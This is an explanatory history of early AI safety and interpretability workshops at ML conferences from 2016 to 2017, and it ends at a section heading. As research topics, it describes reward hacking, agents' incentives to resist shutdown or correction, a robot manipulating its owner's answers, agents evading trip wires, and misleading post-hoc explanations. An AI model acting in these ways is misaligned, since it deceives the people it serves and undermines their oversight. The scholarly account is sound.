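# The first AI safety workshops at machine learning conferences, 2016–2019

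## Background: conference workshops and the state of AI safety research in mid-2016

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing unintended harm. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, had worked on parts of it for years under headings such as robustness and safe exploration, while philosophers and a few small nonprofits wrote about the dangers of machines far more capable than people. Between 2016 and 2019, small groups of researchers brought these concerns to five of the field's main conferences through workshops, which are meetings of a day or two, attached to a large conference, that volunteers propose and run. ICML, NIPS (NeurIPS since late 2018) and ICLR are the leading machine learning conferences, while AAAI and IJCAI are long-established conferences that cover all of AI. Some of the workshops were explicitly about reliability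 or safety, and others were about interpretability, the degree to which people can understand how a model works or why it gave an output.

### How a workshop fits into a conference

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, whereas researchers in other fields would use journals. ICML 2016 ran in New York from 19 to 24 June and followed the usual order of one day of tutorials, three days of main sessions and two days of workshops. For the main sessions, researchers submitted papers of up to eight pages, and authors and reviewers did not know each other's names. ICML's *Call for Papers* required "significant novel results", theoretical or empirical. According to the programme book, ICML's *The 33rd International Conference on Machine Learning* (2016), the conference had 909 reviewers, aimed for three reviews of each of its 1,320 submissions, and accepted 322, or about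 one in four. It published the accepted papers in its proceedings.

Volunteers proposed and ran the workshops. ICML asked researchers to submit proposals by 12 February 2016, naming the topic, organizers, invited speakers and rough schedule, and saying whether they had secured funding. The two workshop chairs and the conference organizers chose among the proposals and were due to reply by 18 March. After that the volunteers were largely on their own in inviting the speakers, choosing the format, building a website and filling up to seven hours a day. They also selected the contributed papers, for which ICML's suggested timetable allowed two weeks. Standards varied with the organizers. One of the 23 workshops that year, on learning from small amounts of data, asked only for two-page abstracts with the authors' names on them, according to the ICML Workshop on Data-Efficient Machine Learning's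 *Call for Contributions*.

ICML and NIPS workshops had no proceedings, so a researcher could present unfinished work at one and still submit it to a main conference later. AAAI, by contrast, published its workshop papers as technical reports. The conferences also paid for little. NIPS (2016) offered four free registrations per workshop day and no travel money for speakers, and noted that some organizers had raised funds elsewhere. A foundation or company interested in a subject could therefore support it at fairly low cost by funding a workshop.

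Workshops were therefore the natural entry point for a new subject. Under ICML's *Call for Tutorials*, tutorials had to cover a "sufficiently mature area", and NIPS reserved its symposia, which were evening sessions for a large audience, for established topics. For workshops, NIPS encouraged open problems and controversial issues, and ICML wanted "emerging and futuristic" ones. Safety research in 2016 consisted largely of problem statements, arguments and toy examples, which a main-conference reviewer looking for significant novel results would have had trouble scoring. A workshop needed only a handful of organizers and the workshop chair's approval. However, acceptance at a workshop was weak evidence of a paper's quality, and the programme tended to reflect whom the organizers already knew.

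### Where researchers discussed safety before June 2016

AAAI had hosted such discussions since the start of 2015. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist in Australia, edited the papers of the first meeting, held in Austin on 25 January, as *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics, Papers from the 2015 AAAI Workshop* (2015). One speaker wrote in a blog post, *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics* (2015), that some participants cared about how society can deploy AI ethically and others about how to make a machine behave ethically. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) raised a different problem in their workshop paper, *Corrigibility*. They called a system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, and pointed out that a rational agent has a default incentive to resist, because it will usually achieve less of what it currently aims at if someone switches it off or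 rewrites its goals.

The second meeting, now called AI, Ethics, and Society, took place in Phoenix on 13 February 2016. *Reports of the 2016 AAAI Workshop Program* (Albrecht, Bouchard and colleagues, 2016) lists seven talks and six posters for the morning. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies risks from very advanced AI, presented a design called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the motive for the design with a machine whose only task is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the actions that some trusted source might plausibly produce and picks at random from, say, the top tenth, rather than searching for the single best action. This makes extreme solutions less likely but somewhat reduces performance. The same morning Walsh, who chaired the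 workshop, gave a talk titled "Why the Technological Singularity May Never Happen". The series continued in 2017, and in February 2018 AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery held a full conference on AI, ethics and society.

The afternoon in Phoenix was devoted to people with grants from the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit. In 2015 the institute had chosen 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million, most of it for up to three years of work. The money came from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes projects ranging from the control of autonomous weapons to the economics of automation. Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, had a project on "unknown unknowns", aspects of the world that a system's designers failed to anticipate.

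Several grants went to value alignment, the problem of making a system pursue what its users or society want. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so a common proposal was to have the machine infer it from their behaviour. Owain Evans's project addressed a flaw in the existing algorithms, which assumed that people choose optimally. A machine using them would conclude from a procrastinator's delays that the procrastinator does not want the work done.

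From 27 May to 17 June 2016, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held the *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*, a series of talks and weekend workshops at MIRI's offices. It ended two days before ICML opened. The series had four themes: transparency, robustness, preference specification, and the interaction of several agents. The programme includes a talk by Dylan Hadfield-Menell of UC Berkeley that connects value alignment to corrigibility.

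Hadfield-Menell modeled the off-switch as a game between a robot and a human. In a simple version, the robot considers an action but does not know its value to the human, *U*. Acting at once has expected value E[*U*], and switching itself off has value 0. If the robot waits and lets the human decide, a rational human will allow the action only when *U* is positive, so waiting has expected value E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never lower than either alternative. For example, if *U* is equally likely to be +10 or −6, acting at once has an expected value of 2 and waiting has an expected value of 5. The incentive to wait comes from the robot's uncertainty, so a robot that is sure of *U* gains nothing by waiting, and if the human sometimes errs, it has a reason to bypass the switch.

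Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, Paul Christiano, Stefano Ermon and Taylor all spoke in both Phoenix and Berkeley, which suggests how small the group of researchers was. The group had not yet held its own meeting at a leading machine learning conference.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

On 21 June 2016, during ICML, six researchers posted *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which described AI safety in terms familiar to machine learning researchers. The six were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané from Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt from Stanford, Paul Christiano from UC Berkeley and John Schulman from OpenAI. Google announced the paper the next day. On 23 June, Steinhardt and five others ran the ICML workshop Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, which they had proposed months earlier. Christiano held a grant from the Future of Life Institute, and Karnofsky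 (2016), in a note also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote that four of the paper's six authors were friends and technical advisors of Open Philanthropy.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, which it defines as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. In an accident, a system built for a task that its designer had in mind, perhaps only informally, does something harmful and unexpected. The definition excludes privacy, fairness, security and deliberate misuse, although Amodei and colleagues listed them as related problems. They sorted accidents by cause. The designer may have specified the wrong objective, or the objective may have been right but impractical to check often enough, or the problem may have arisen in learning despite a correct objective. Most of their examples involve reinforcement learning,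 in which a program (the "agent") tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to maximize it. They illustrated each of the five problems with a fictional robot that cleans an office.

The first problem is negative side effects. The robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster, and its reward doesn't account for vases. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the office contains too many breakable things to list. More generally, the designer could penalize any change to the environment, measured as the distance *d*(*sᵢ*, *s₀*) between its present and initial states. But a robot with that penalty would also try to stop everybody else from changing anything. The penalty could instead be based on a comparison with what would have happened if the robot had stayed passive. This avoids the problem, but passivity is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly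 does nothing while carrying a heavy box will drop it.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designer did not intend. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no messes can disable its own vision. If the designer rewards it for using bleach, because heavy use of bleach usually goes with a clean office, the robot can pour the bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues also described a real case, in which a program meant to evolve a timekeeping circuit produced a radio that picked up emissions from a nearby computer. They suspected that such cases had general causes, including that a robot sees the office only through imperfect sensors, and that a measure which tracks success under ordinary conditions can stop doing so once a system optimizes it hard. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Skalse and colleagues gave a formal definition in 2022, calling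 a reward function hackable when optimizing it can decrease the true reward.

The problem of scalable oversight arises when people can't give a system good feedback on everything it does. A cleaning robot, for example, should throw out stray candy wrappers but put aside stray cellphones. It could ask people whether they have lost anything, but it can't ask about every object. Amodei and colleagues proposed studying this problem with agents that see their reward on only a small share of attempts but are judged on all of them. In the simplest experiment they suggested, an agent sees its reward on a random 10% of attempts at an easy control task, such as balancing a pole, and researchers compare how fast it learns with the ordinary case, in which it sees its reward every time.

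Safe exploration concerns what an agent does while it is learning, when it has to try actions whose results it cannot foresee. The cleaning robot, for example, should experiment with ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Engineers usually programmed safeguards by hand, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it came too close to the ground. This works when the designers know every serious danger in advance, which is much less likely for a system that runs a power grid.

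Distributional shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it encounters in use. Cleaning strategies that a robot learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor, and a robot trained without any examples of pets might try to wash one with soap. Amodei and colleagues wanted a model that would often perform well on the new data and could detect when it was performing badly. Some of them had seen speech recognition systems trained on clean recordings do very poorly on noisy ones, often with high confidence in their wrong answers.

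One standard remedy gives each training example *x* the weight *p\**(*x*)/*p₀*(*x*). If noisy recordings make up 10% of the training data but 50% of the data in use, each noisy recording counts five times. The method assumes that the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same, and nobody can test that without correct answers from the new setting. If the assumption is false, the system may fail without warning. When the two distributions are far apart, the weights also become very large and the estimates become unreliable.

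Sometimes people cause the shift deliberately. MIRI's colloquium programme gives the example of a spam filter whose wide use leads spammers to change what they send. An adversarial example is a more precise attack of this sort, in which an input is altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. For instance, slight changes to a photograph's pixels can make a classifier mislabel it. Amodei and colleagues mentioned adversarial examples only briefly, as a route to reward hacking. If a neural network computes the reward, an agent seeking high reward may find situations that the network wrongly scores as excellent, even without an attacker.

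### The case for leaving out superintelligence

Much of the earlier public discussion of AI accidents had been about superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human. Amodei and colleagues thought researchers could discuss accidents productively without such scenarios, which could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), Google's announcement, likewise called for grounding the concerns in real machine learning research. This focus on current research suited the audience. In an interview with Amodei and the risk researcher Seth Baum, Conn (2016) recalled how often researchers at that summer's White House symposia on AI had insisted that talks should cover only short-term issues.

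In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues focused on practical problems more as a choice of method than because they judged the larger dangers unreal. They called the risk of larger accidents "more difficult to gauge" and expected their five problems to grow as systems became more autonomous. They also kept several questions from the older literature, including how to stop an agent from tampering with its own reward and how to ensure people can shut it down. They added a list of experiments that a graduate student could start on at once. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, welcomed the problems as relevant to both near-term and long-term safety. She was a sympathetic reader, listed as staff at the Future of Life Institute and thanked in the paper for feedback.

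The approach was open to two objections, and the paper contains some support for both. An engineer could reply that ordinary testing takes care of such faults. Amodei and colleagues granted that in simple systems the reward problems may never occur, or that designers can correct them without much harm, so their case for urgency rested on a forecast about more capable agents in more complex settings. Someone worried about superintelligence could reply that experiments on weak systems will miss the failures that matter most. Amodei and colleagues conceded that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize trip wires, which are loopholes that designers plant to catch an agent that cheats, and might avoid them and go on cheating less visibly.

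The forecast has held up, at least on reward hacking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls reward hacking "a practical daily issue" and gives examples such as a language model that learns to write long explanations because the model that scores it associates length with quality.

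## Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild and Aligned Artificial Intelligence, 2016–2017

Between June 2016 and December 2017, a changing group of researchers ran four one-day workshops, two at ICML and two at NIPS. They called the first three Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild (that is, in real use rather than in the laboratory) and the fourth Aligned Artificial Intelligence. Only Jacob Steinhardt helped organize all four.

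| Event | Organizers | Main topics in the call |
|---|---|---|
| ICML, New York, 23 June 2016 | Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang (Stanford), Thomas Dietterich (Oregon State), Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor (MIRI), Adrian Weller (Cambridge) | Robustness, adaptation, monitoring |
| NIPS, Barcelona, 9 December 2016 | Steinhardt, Liang, Weller, Dylan Hadfield-Menell (UC Berkeley), David Duvenaud (Toronto) | Robustness, awareness, adaptation, value learning, monitoring |
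| ICML, Sydney, 11 August 2017 | Hadfield-Menell and Smitha Milli (UC Berkeley), Steinhardt, Weller | Robustness, awareness, adaptation, monitoring, value alignment, reward hacking, human factors |
| NIPS, Long Beach, 9 December 2017 | Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan (UC Berkeley), Steinhardt, Duvenaud, David Krueger (Montreal) | Learning complex rewards, engineering reliable systems, bounded rationality and incomplete information |

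### The first call and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

The New York workshop took place two days after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out, but the paper did not start the series. Proposals for ICML workshops were due in February 2016, and the call for papers, Steinhardt's *CfP* (2016), went out on 5 April, eleven weeks before the paper.

The workshop and the paper had a common origin. Steinhardt worked on both, and Amodei and colleagues thanked Taylor and Hadfield-Menell for discussions and Krueger for detailed feedback. They also wrote that informal posts about safety by two of them had inspired parts of the paper. The paper may still have influenced the later workshops. For example, "reward hacking" is a heading in the 2017 call and does not appear in the first one, but this evidence is only circumstantial.

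The organizers opened the first call by asking how anyone can be confident that a system that performed well in the past will keep doing so when its inputs are new or come from an adversary. Under robustness, they asked how a system can identify bad inputs and respond conservatively when failure would have serious consequences. Adaptation covered large changes in a system's environment, including the extreme case where the data it encounters in use do not overlap with its training data at all. Monitoring covered people's need to judge for themselves whether a large system still works and to intervene if it doesn't.

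Distributional shift is the only one of the paper's five problems that the call covered thoroughly. The call gave value alignment half a sentence, on how an agent should act in a radically new context when it is uncertain about its loss function, the measure of error that it tries to minimize. But the organizers wanted AI systems to be "robust and beneficial in the long run", and MIRI used the phrase "robust and beneficial" for its colloquium that summer.

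### Barcelona, December 2016

For the second workshop, Steinhardt's September *CfP* (2016) added two topics. "Awareness" meant that a system should recognize its limits and signal when it can no longer make reliable predictions. "Value learning" covered how a system can learn what people want when they want many things, and how it should act while it is unsure. Dietterich and the two MIRI researchers had left the organizing group, and Hadfield-Menell, whose research was on value alignment, had joined it.

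The summary in the workshop book that NIPS (2016) produced two days before the event lists only four topics and omits value learning. The organizers may have written the summary earlier, for their proposal, but people who chose their workshop from the book would have expected a day on reliability engineering.

The schedule had twelve talks, including three by Zinkevich and Sculley, both of Google. Zinkevich offered rules for reliable machine learning, while Sculley presented a scoring rubric for systems in production and a debugger for TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software. Kochenderfer described how to build and validate the AI used in the next generation of aircraft collision avoidance systems. Amodei and colleagues had praised the formal verification of the existing federal collision avoidance system, but noted that such work had not focused much on modern machine learning, where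 formal verification is often infeasible.

Several speakers discussed adversaries. Goodfellow talked about adversarial examples and how to train against them, and Suciu about exploitable bugs in machine learning software. Mansour modeled the problem as a game in which an adversary corrupts the input using one of a fixed set of rules and a predictor tries to recover the truth. The adversary must choose the rule before seeing the clean input in one version and can choose it afterward in the other. Mansour and coauthors had found efficient, near-optimal strategies for both versions.

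Dragan's "Learning Reliable Objectives" was the only talk whose title referred to what a system should aim for. Judging by their titles, the other eleven talks would have suited a workshop whose organizers had no interest in long-term safety.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which co-sponsored the workshop, nevertheless described it throughout as a safety event and counted 29 "cutting-edge papers in AI safety". In *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, Krakovna (2016) listed six papers from the whole conference that were relevant to long-term safety, three of them from this workshop. The counts differ because CSER apparently included every paper the workshop accepted, whereas Krakovna was looking for work that bears on much more capable systems. As a sponsor, CSER also had an interest in the larger number, and Krakovna described her list as "some papers",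 so more than three may have met her standard. None of her three is among the scheduled talks, so they were presumably posters.

Most of Krakovna's list concerned inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes someone's behaviour and infers the reward function that would explain it. According to a later blog post, *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, people in the early to mid 2010s expected to use this technique for alignment. Krakovna thought the technique was promising but hoped for more variety the following year.

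### Agents that influence the reward they are learning

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes before it acts. Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike's workshop paper, "Towards Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning", is about an agent that does both at once. According to Krakovna, they studied the incentives of an agent that tries to learn its reward function while maximizing the reward, and discussed ways to make it less inclined to manipulate the learning process.

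An example shows where the incentive comes from. Suppose a household robot must find out whether its owner wants the garage tidied or the attic cleared. The garage is easy and would earn the robot 10 points, while the attic would earn it only 4. The robot thinks the two are equally likely. If it asks a neutral question and does what the owner says, it can expect (10 + 4)/2 = 7 points. If it can word the question so that the owner always says "garage", it can expect 10. A robot that maximizes the reward it ends up with will therefore ask the leading question.

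This happens when the answer that defines the reward depends on the robot's own behaviour. Uncertainty alone does not cause it. If the owner has already decided, a neutral question only reveals the decision, and the robot cannot push the answer towards the easier job. The robot's influence also complicates the off-switch game, in which an uncertain robot has reason to wait for the human's decision. Waiting is a much weaker safeguard if the robot can influence that decision.

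### Off switches and obedience

The second paper, a poster by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell, "Should Robots Have Off Switches?", examined the adverse effects of giving agents an incentive to comply in the off-switch game. The three returned to these effects with Dragan in a full paper in May 2017, *Should Robots be Obedient?*, which gave the example of a self-driving car. The car should let its owner take over when she thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident.

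In their model, a human gives a robot an order at each step, and the robot decides whether to follow it. Only the human knows what she wants, but she sometimes makes mistakes. The probability that she orders an action is proportional to exp(*Q*/*β*), where *Q* is the action's value to her and *β* measures how error-prone she is. At *β* = 2, the usual setting in their simulations, a human choosing between two actions that differ in value by 2 would order the better one about 73% of the time.

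A robot that always obeys a human carries out her mistaken orders too. A robot could instead treat all her orders so far as evidence about her preferences and take the action with the highest expected value given that evidence. Milli and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting where each situation is independent of the last, this second robot never does worse in expectation than the obedient one. They also proved that blind obedience is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. In the long run, the more often she errs, the more she gains from a robot that sometimes disobeys.

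All this assumes that the robot has the right model of the human, but Milli and colleagues thought it almost certainly would not. If the model leaves out something she cares about, the robot mistakes sensible orders for errors and disobeys too often, and she may be better off with a robot that always obeys. If the model includes irrelevant features, the robot obeys more than it should but still does better than one that always obeys, so they recommended that designers err towards more complex models. They also favoured maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the preferences that make the human's orders most probable. A robot that uses this method will follow the human's first order if some set of preferences would make that order optimal. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

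Researchers are still working on the question. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) that a machine that refuses an order must be able to explain why, and that its operators should reject the refusal in some cases because machines are sometimes wrong.

### Intrinsic fear

The third paper, *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016), addresses a fault in the deep Q-network, or DQN, a standard algorithm in which a neural network learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. A DQN usually trains on a store of recent experiences. When the agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, it in effect causes its own distributional shift, because its new experiences no longer contain the catastrophe and the old ones eventually drop out of the store. The network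 then forgets the catastrophe, and the agent drifts back towards it and makes the same mistake again. A large penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the network forgets the penalty too.

Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability *F*(*s*) that a state *s* will lead to catastrophe within *k* steps. It trains on dangerous and safe states in equal numbers, and it never discards the dangerous ones, which are few enough to keep. In the March 2018 version of the paper, when an action earns reward *r* and leads to state *s′*, the target that the DQN learns from is

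*y* = *r* + maxₐ *Q*(*s′*, *a*) − *λF*(*s′*)

The first two terms are the usual target, the immediate reward plus the network's estimate of the best future reward from *s′*. The third subtracts the predicted chance of catastrophe, multiplied by a weight *λ*.

Suppose a risky move has an ordinary target of 10 and a 30% chance of catastrophe within *k* steps, while a safer move has a target of 8 and a 1% chance. An ordinary DQN chooses the risky move. With *λ* = 10, the risky move scores 10 − 3 = 7 and the safer one 8 − 0.1 = 7.9, so the agent chooses the safer move. With *λ* = 5, the scores are 8.5 and 7.95, so it chooses the risky one. The choice changes at a *λ* of about 7, and the designer has to set *λ*.

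In the simplest test, a game called Adventure Seeker, a player on a hill earns more the higher she stands but falls off if she goes too far. A DQN soon learned the solution, which is to turn back before the edge, but as training continued it began always walking uphill and kept falling off. With *k* = 5 and *λ* = 40, all the agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Lipton and colleagues also tried just showing the DQN its stored catastrophes more often, and found no improvement.

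The safety benefit was less clear on three Atari video games, with *λ* = 0.5 and every lost life counted as a catastrophe. The agents with fear scored higher than the ordinary DQN in all three, but in Seaquest they died about as often. Lipton and colleagues suspected that the agents had learned to trade lives for points. The formula allows this because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

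The method has other limits, most of which are apparent from the paper itself:

- The designer has to know roughly how early a warning must come. In a pole-balancing task, some agents recognized danger only five moves ahead, when it was too late to recover, so Lipton and colleagues set *k* to 20.
- The guarantee weakens as *λ* grows. For rewards between 0 and 1, Lipton and colleagues proved that the penalty reduces average reward by at most *λε*, where *ε* is the probability that the best policy visits dangerous states. If *ε* is 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 with *λ* = 0.5, but it could be as much as 0.4 with *λ* = 40.
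- The fear model learns from catastrophes that have already happened. It can stop an agent from repeating a mistake indefinitely, but it can't prevent the first one, which is what matters most for a self-driving car.

### From reliability to alignment in 2017

The final call for the Sydney workshop, which Weller sent on behalf of the four organizers, had seven headings. The questions under "value alignment" repeated word for word those the organizers had asked under "value learning" the year before. Reward hacking and human factors were new. Under human factors, the organizers asked what happens to a system's guarantees if the people who use it are "suboptimal or even adversarial", which is close to the subject of Milli's paper from that May. Submissions could be up to four pages long, with the authors' names on them. The call set two deadlines a month apart so that people who needed to arrange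 travel could get an early answer.

As in Barcelona, the printed summary was more conventional than the call. The workshop book from ICML (2017) lists three themes, robustness, awareness and adaptation, to be considered in the context of "complex human factors". It does not mention value alignment or reward hacking.

Four months later the organizers put alignment in the title. In *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues began by observing that misaligned incentives are a common problem with human agents and that people should expect similar problems with artificial ones. They divided alignment into three challenges, the second of which was engineering reliable systems, including robustness to distributional shift and adversarial data, whereas in 2016 value learning had been one of five parts of reliability.

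The two workshops covered much of the same research. Goodfellow spoke in Barcelona on adversarial examples and adversarial training, and his talk in Long Beach was titled *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI*. Leike, who co-wrote the Barcelona paper on interactive learning, gave a talk called *Learning Reward Functions* (2017).

The remaining challenge, bounded rationality, is learning from people who make mistakes. Owain Evans, whose grant project had dealt with procrastinators, gave a talk on *Machine Learning for Human Deliberative Judgment* (2017). In slides from that January, Evans (2017) noted that systematic mistakes can make inverse reinforcement learning's inferences arbitrarily wrong, but a modified algorithm can recover the true preferences in some simple problems.

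Security had its own workshop the day before, with Liang among the organizers. In *Machine Learning and Computer Security*, Steinhardt, Papernot and colleagues wrote that a science of security for machine learning had proved elusive, partly because the source of a system's data is hard to trace and partly because the field lacked suitable formal definitions. By December 2017, the questions that one workshop had covered in 2016 were split between two, so researchers interested mainly in attacks and defenses no longer had to attend a workshop on alignment to discuss them.

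### Who paid, and why

The Open Philanthropy Project, CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which is also in Cambridge, sponsored the Barcelona workshop. All three were interested in the long-term effects of AI. CSER said that regular workshops such as this one "embed safety in the wider field" and give researchers somewhere to publish. The publishing benefit was modest because NIPS workshops had no proceedings, but a poster in Barcelona let researchers show their work to machine learning researchers at a conference of almost 6,000 people.

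Open Philanthropy recommended a small grant of $6,771 to Stanford for the 2017 security workshop, under its programme on risks from advanced AI. Good Ventures, the foundation that financed many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists it as $2,539. Open Philanthropy updated its amount in June 2020, so the lower figure is probably the original.

In May 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,337,600 over four years for research by Liang, one of the organizers, and about three graduate students. This was roughly 200 times the larger figure for the workshop. According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017), it was one of several planned grants to leading AI researchers, intended to bring younger researchers into the area, make technical progress, and further establish AI safety research as a field.

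Liang's proposed topics would have fitted the first Reliable Machine Learning call quite well. They included defenses against adversarial attacks, models that detect when they are uncertain, and ways of specifying goals in ordinary language. Liang thought researchers could measure progress on these topics and that the general principles were reasonably likely to help with catastrophic risks, though that would be much harder to evaluate. Open Philanthropy disagreed with Liang about which problems were most important and promising, but it recommended the grant and left the research agenda open, expecting to work through the disagreements over time.

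## The interpretability workshops and the 2017 debate

In 2016, researchers who wanted people to understand machine learning models held their own workshops on the same days as Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, at ICML in June and at NIPS in December. Percy Liang helped organize the ICML reliability workshop in New York and, according to the *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016), was an invited speaker at the interpretability workshop.

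| Event | Organizers | Safety in the organizers' description |
|---|---|---|
| Human Interpretability in Machine Learning, ICML, New York, 23 June 2016 | Been Kim (Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence), Dmitry Malioutov and Kush Varshney (IBM) | Not mentioned |
| Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems, NIPS, Barcelona, 9 December 2016 | Andrew Gordon Wilson, Been Kim, William Herlands | Not mentioned |
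| Interpretable Machine Learning (symposium), NIPS, Long Beach, 7 December 2017 | Wilson, Jason Yosinski, Patrice Simard, Rich Caruana, Herlands | "Safe AI" as one of nine related fields; self-driving cars |
| Transparent and Interpretable Machine Learning in Safety Critical Environments, NIPS, Long Beach, 8 December 2017 | Alessandra Tosi (Mind Foundry), Alfredo Vellido (Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya), Mauricio Álvarez (Sheffield) | Central, mainly in health care and robotics |

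### How far the organizers presented the work as safety research

In ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016), Kim, Malioutov and Varshney gave a technical reason for meeting. They wrote that advances in optimization and statistics had produced "black-box" models, whose workings people cannot follow, and that researchers were starting to use the same advances to build interpretable ones. At the NIPS workshop in Barcelona, Wilson, Kim and Herlands hoped that interpreting models would teach people about the world. Their example in the workshop book was a model that predicts crime. Its learned structure might show what drives crime and so lead to better policy.

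Most of the Barcelona papers, whose abstracts appear in the Nuit Blanche blog post *#NIPS2016* (2016), offered new ways to build or inspect models. Grad-CAM, for example, highlights the regions of an image that most influenced a neural network's prediction. A few papers would also have suited the reliability workshop, such as one on a method that searches for subgroups whose risk a classifier consistently over- or underestimates.

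The organizers began to mention safety in 2017. ICML's *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)* called for models that doctors, judges and executives could trust and "safely" use. The NIPS symposium *Interpretable Machine Learning* argued that black-box models would not be enough for safe self-driving cars, because engineers need to understand their "rare but costly mistakes". But it put the crime example first, and none of the 25 papers in its proceedings has "safe" or "safety" in its title.

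Tosi, Vellido and Álvarez addressed AI safety most directly. In their call for papers, NIPS's *Transparent and Interpretable Machine Learning in Safety Critical Environments* (2017), they invited work on reinforcement learning and safety and mentioned preventing "unintended and harmful behaviour", which is almost exactly how Amodei and colleagues had defined accidents. Dario Amodei, by then at OpenAI, spoke at the workshop, but the conference lists his talk only as *Invited talk 6* (2017).

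The organizers' main concerns were more immediate than those of the alignment workshop the next day. They emphasized health care and opened with a European data protection law, due to take effect in 2018, that they thought gave citizens a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The accepted papers included work on treating sepsis and diagnosing diabetic eye disease, as well as two papers on reinforcement learning under safety constraints.

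### What counts as an explanation

Zachary Lipton, who was also lead author on the intrinsic fear paper, thought that researchers were calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), his paper for the New York workshop, argued that the word covered several distinct ideas. People ask for interpretability when a model's test score doesn't capture everything they want from it. Some want grounds for trusting the model or evidence that it is fair, while others want hypotheses about what causes what.

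Lipton separated transparency from post-hoc explanation. A model is transparent if people can understand how it works, which might mean any of the following:

- A person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- Each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning.
- The training algorithm is well understood, so that researchers can prove, for instance, that it will settle on a unique solution.

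A post-hoc explanation gives useful information about a prediction without necessarily revealing how the model made it. The explanation could be a sentence, a heat map over an image or a list of similar cases. Lipton noted that human decisions are interpretable only in this sense, since people may use one process to make a decision and another to explain it.

Whether linear models are more interpretable than neural networks therefore depends on the definition. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. With enough inputs, nobody can follow the whole calculation, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow. Individual weights can also be misleading. For example, the weight on vaccination may suggest that it raises or lowers the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weakened immunity.

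Lipton was also wary of post-hoc explanations, because a system tuned to satisfy people might learn to give plausible but misleading ones. He compared this to college admissions, where appeals to "leadership" or "originality" have often disguised discrimination. He asked researchers to state which definition of interpretability they were using and, if they offered post-hoc explanations, to set a clear objective and show that the explanations met it.

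Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard took up the problem of evidence in Barcelona, in a talk based on joint work with Kim. She said that asking for interpretability was as vague as asking for "good predictions", which researchers had long since replaced with specific measures. Two months later, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability broadly, as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". They were more specific about how to test it, and described three kinds of evaluation:

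- **Application-grounded:** real users do the real task. For a diagnostic model, researchers would test whether its explanations help doctors make better diagnoses, and compare them with explanations written by people. This gives the strongest evidence but costs the most.
- **Human-grounded:** people, often without special expertise, do a simpler task. They might see an explanation and an input and try to predict the model's output. This is cheaper, but success doesn't guarantee that the explanation will help a doctor.
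- **Functionally-grounded:** no people take part. Researchers measure a stand-in for interpretability, such as how few features a model uses. This is most appropriate when earlier experiments with people have shown that the stand-in is a good one.

Researchers had done too little of this testing by the end of 2017. The organizers of another workshop that December, *Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning* at NIPS, wrote that the practical usefulness of the proposed methods "still needs to be demonstrated".

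Doshi-Velez and Kim also asked when people need explanations. They thought the need arises when a problem's formal statement is incomplete, as with safety, for example, where nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. But they saw no need for explanations when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when researchers have studied a problem so well that people trust the system anyway. Their examples of such systems included aircraft collision avoidance, which Kochenderfer discussed at the reliability workshop on the day of Doshi-Velez's talk.

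### The pneumonia model

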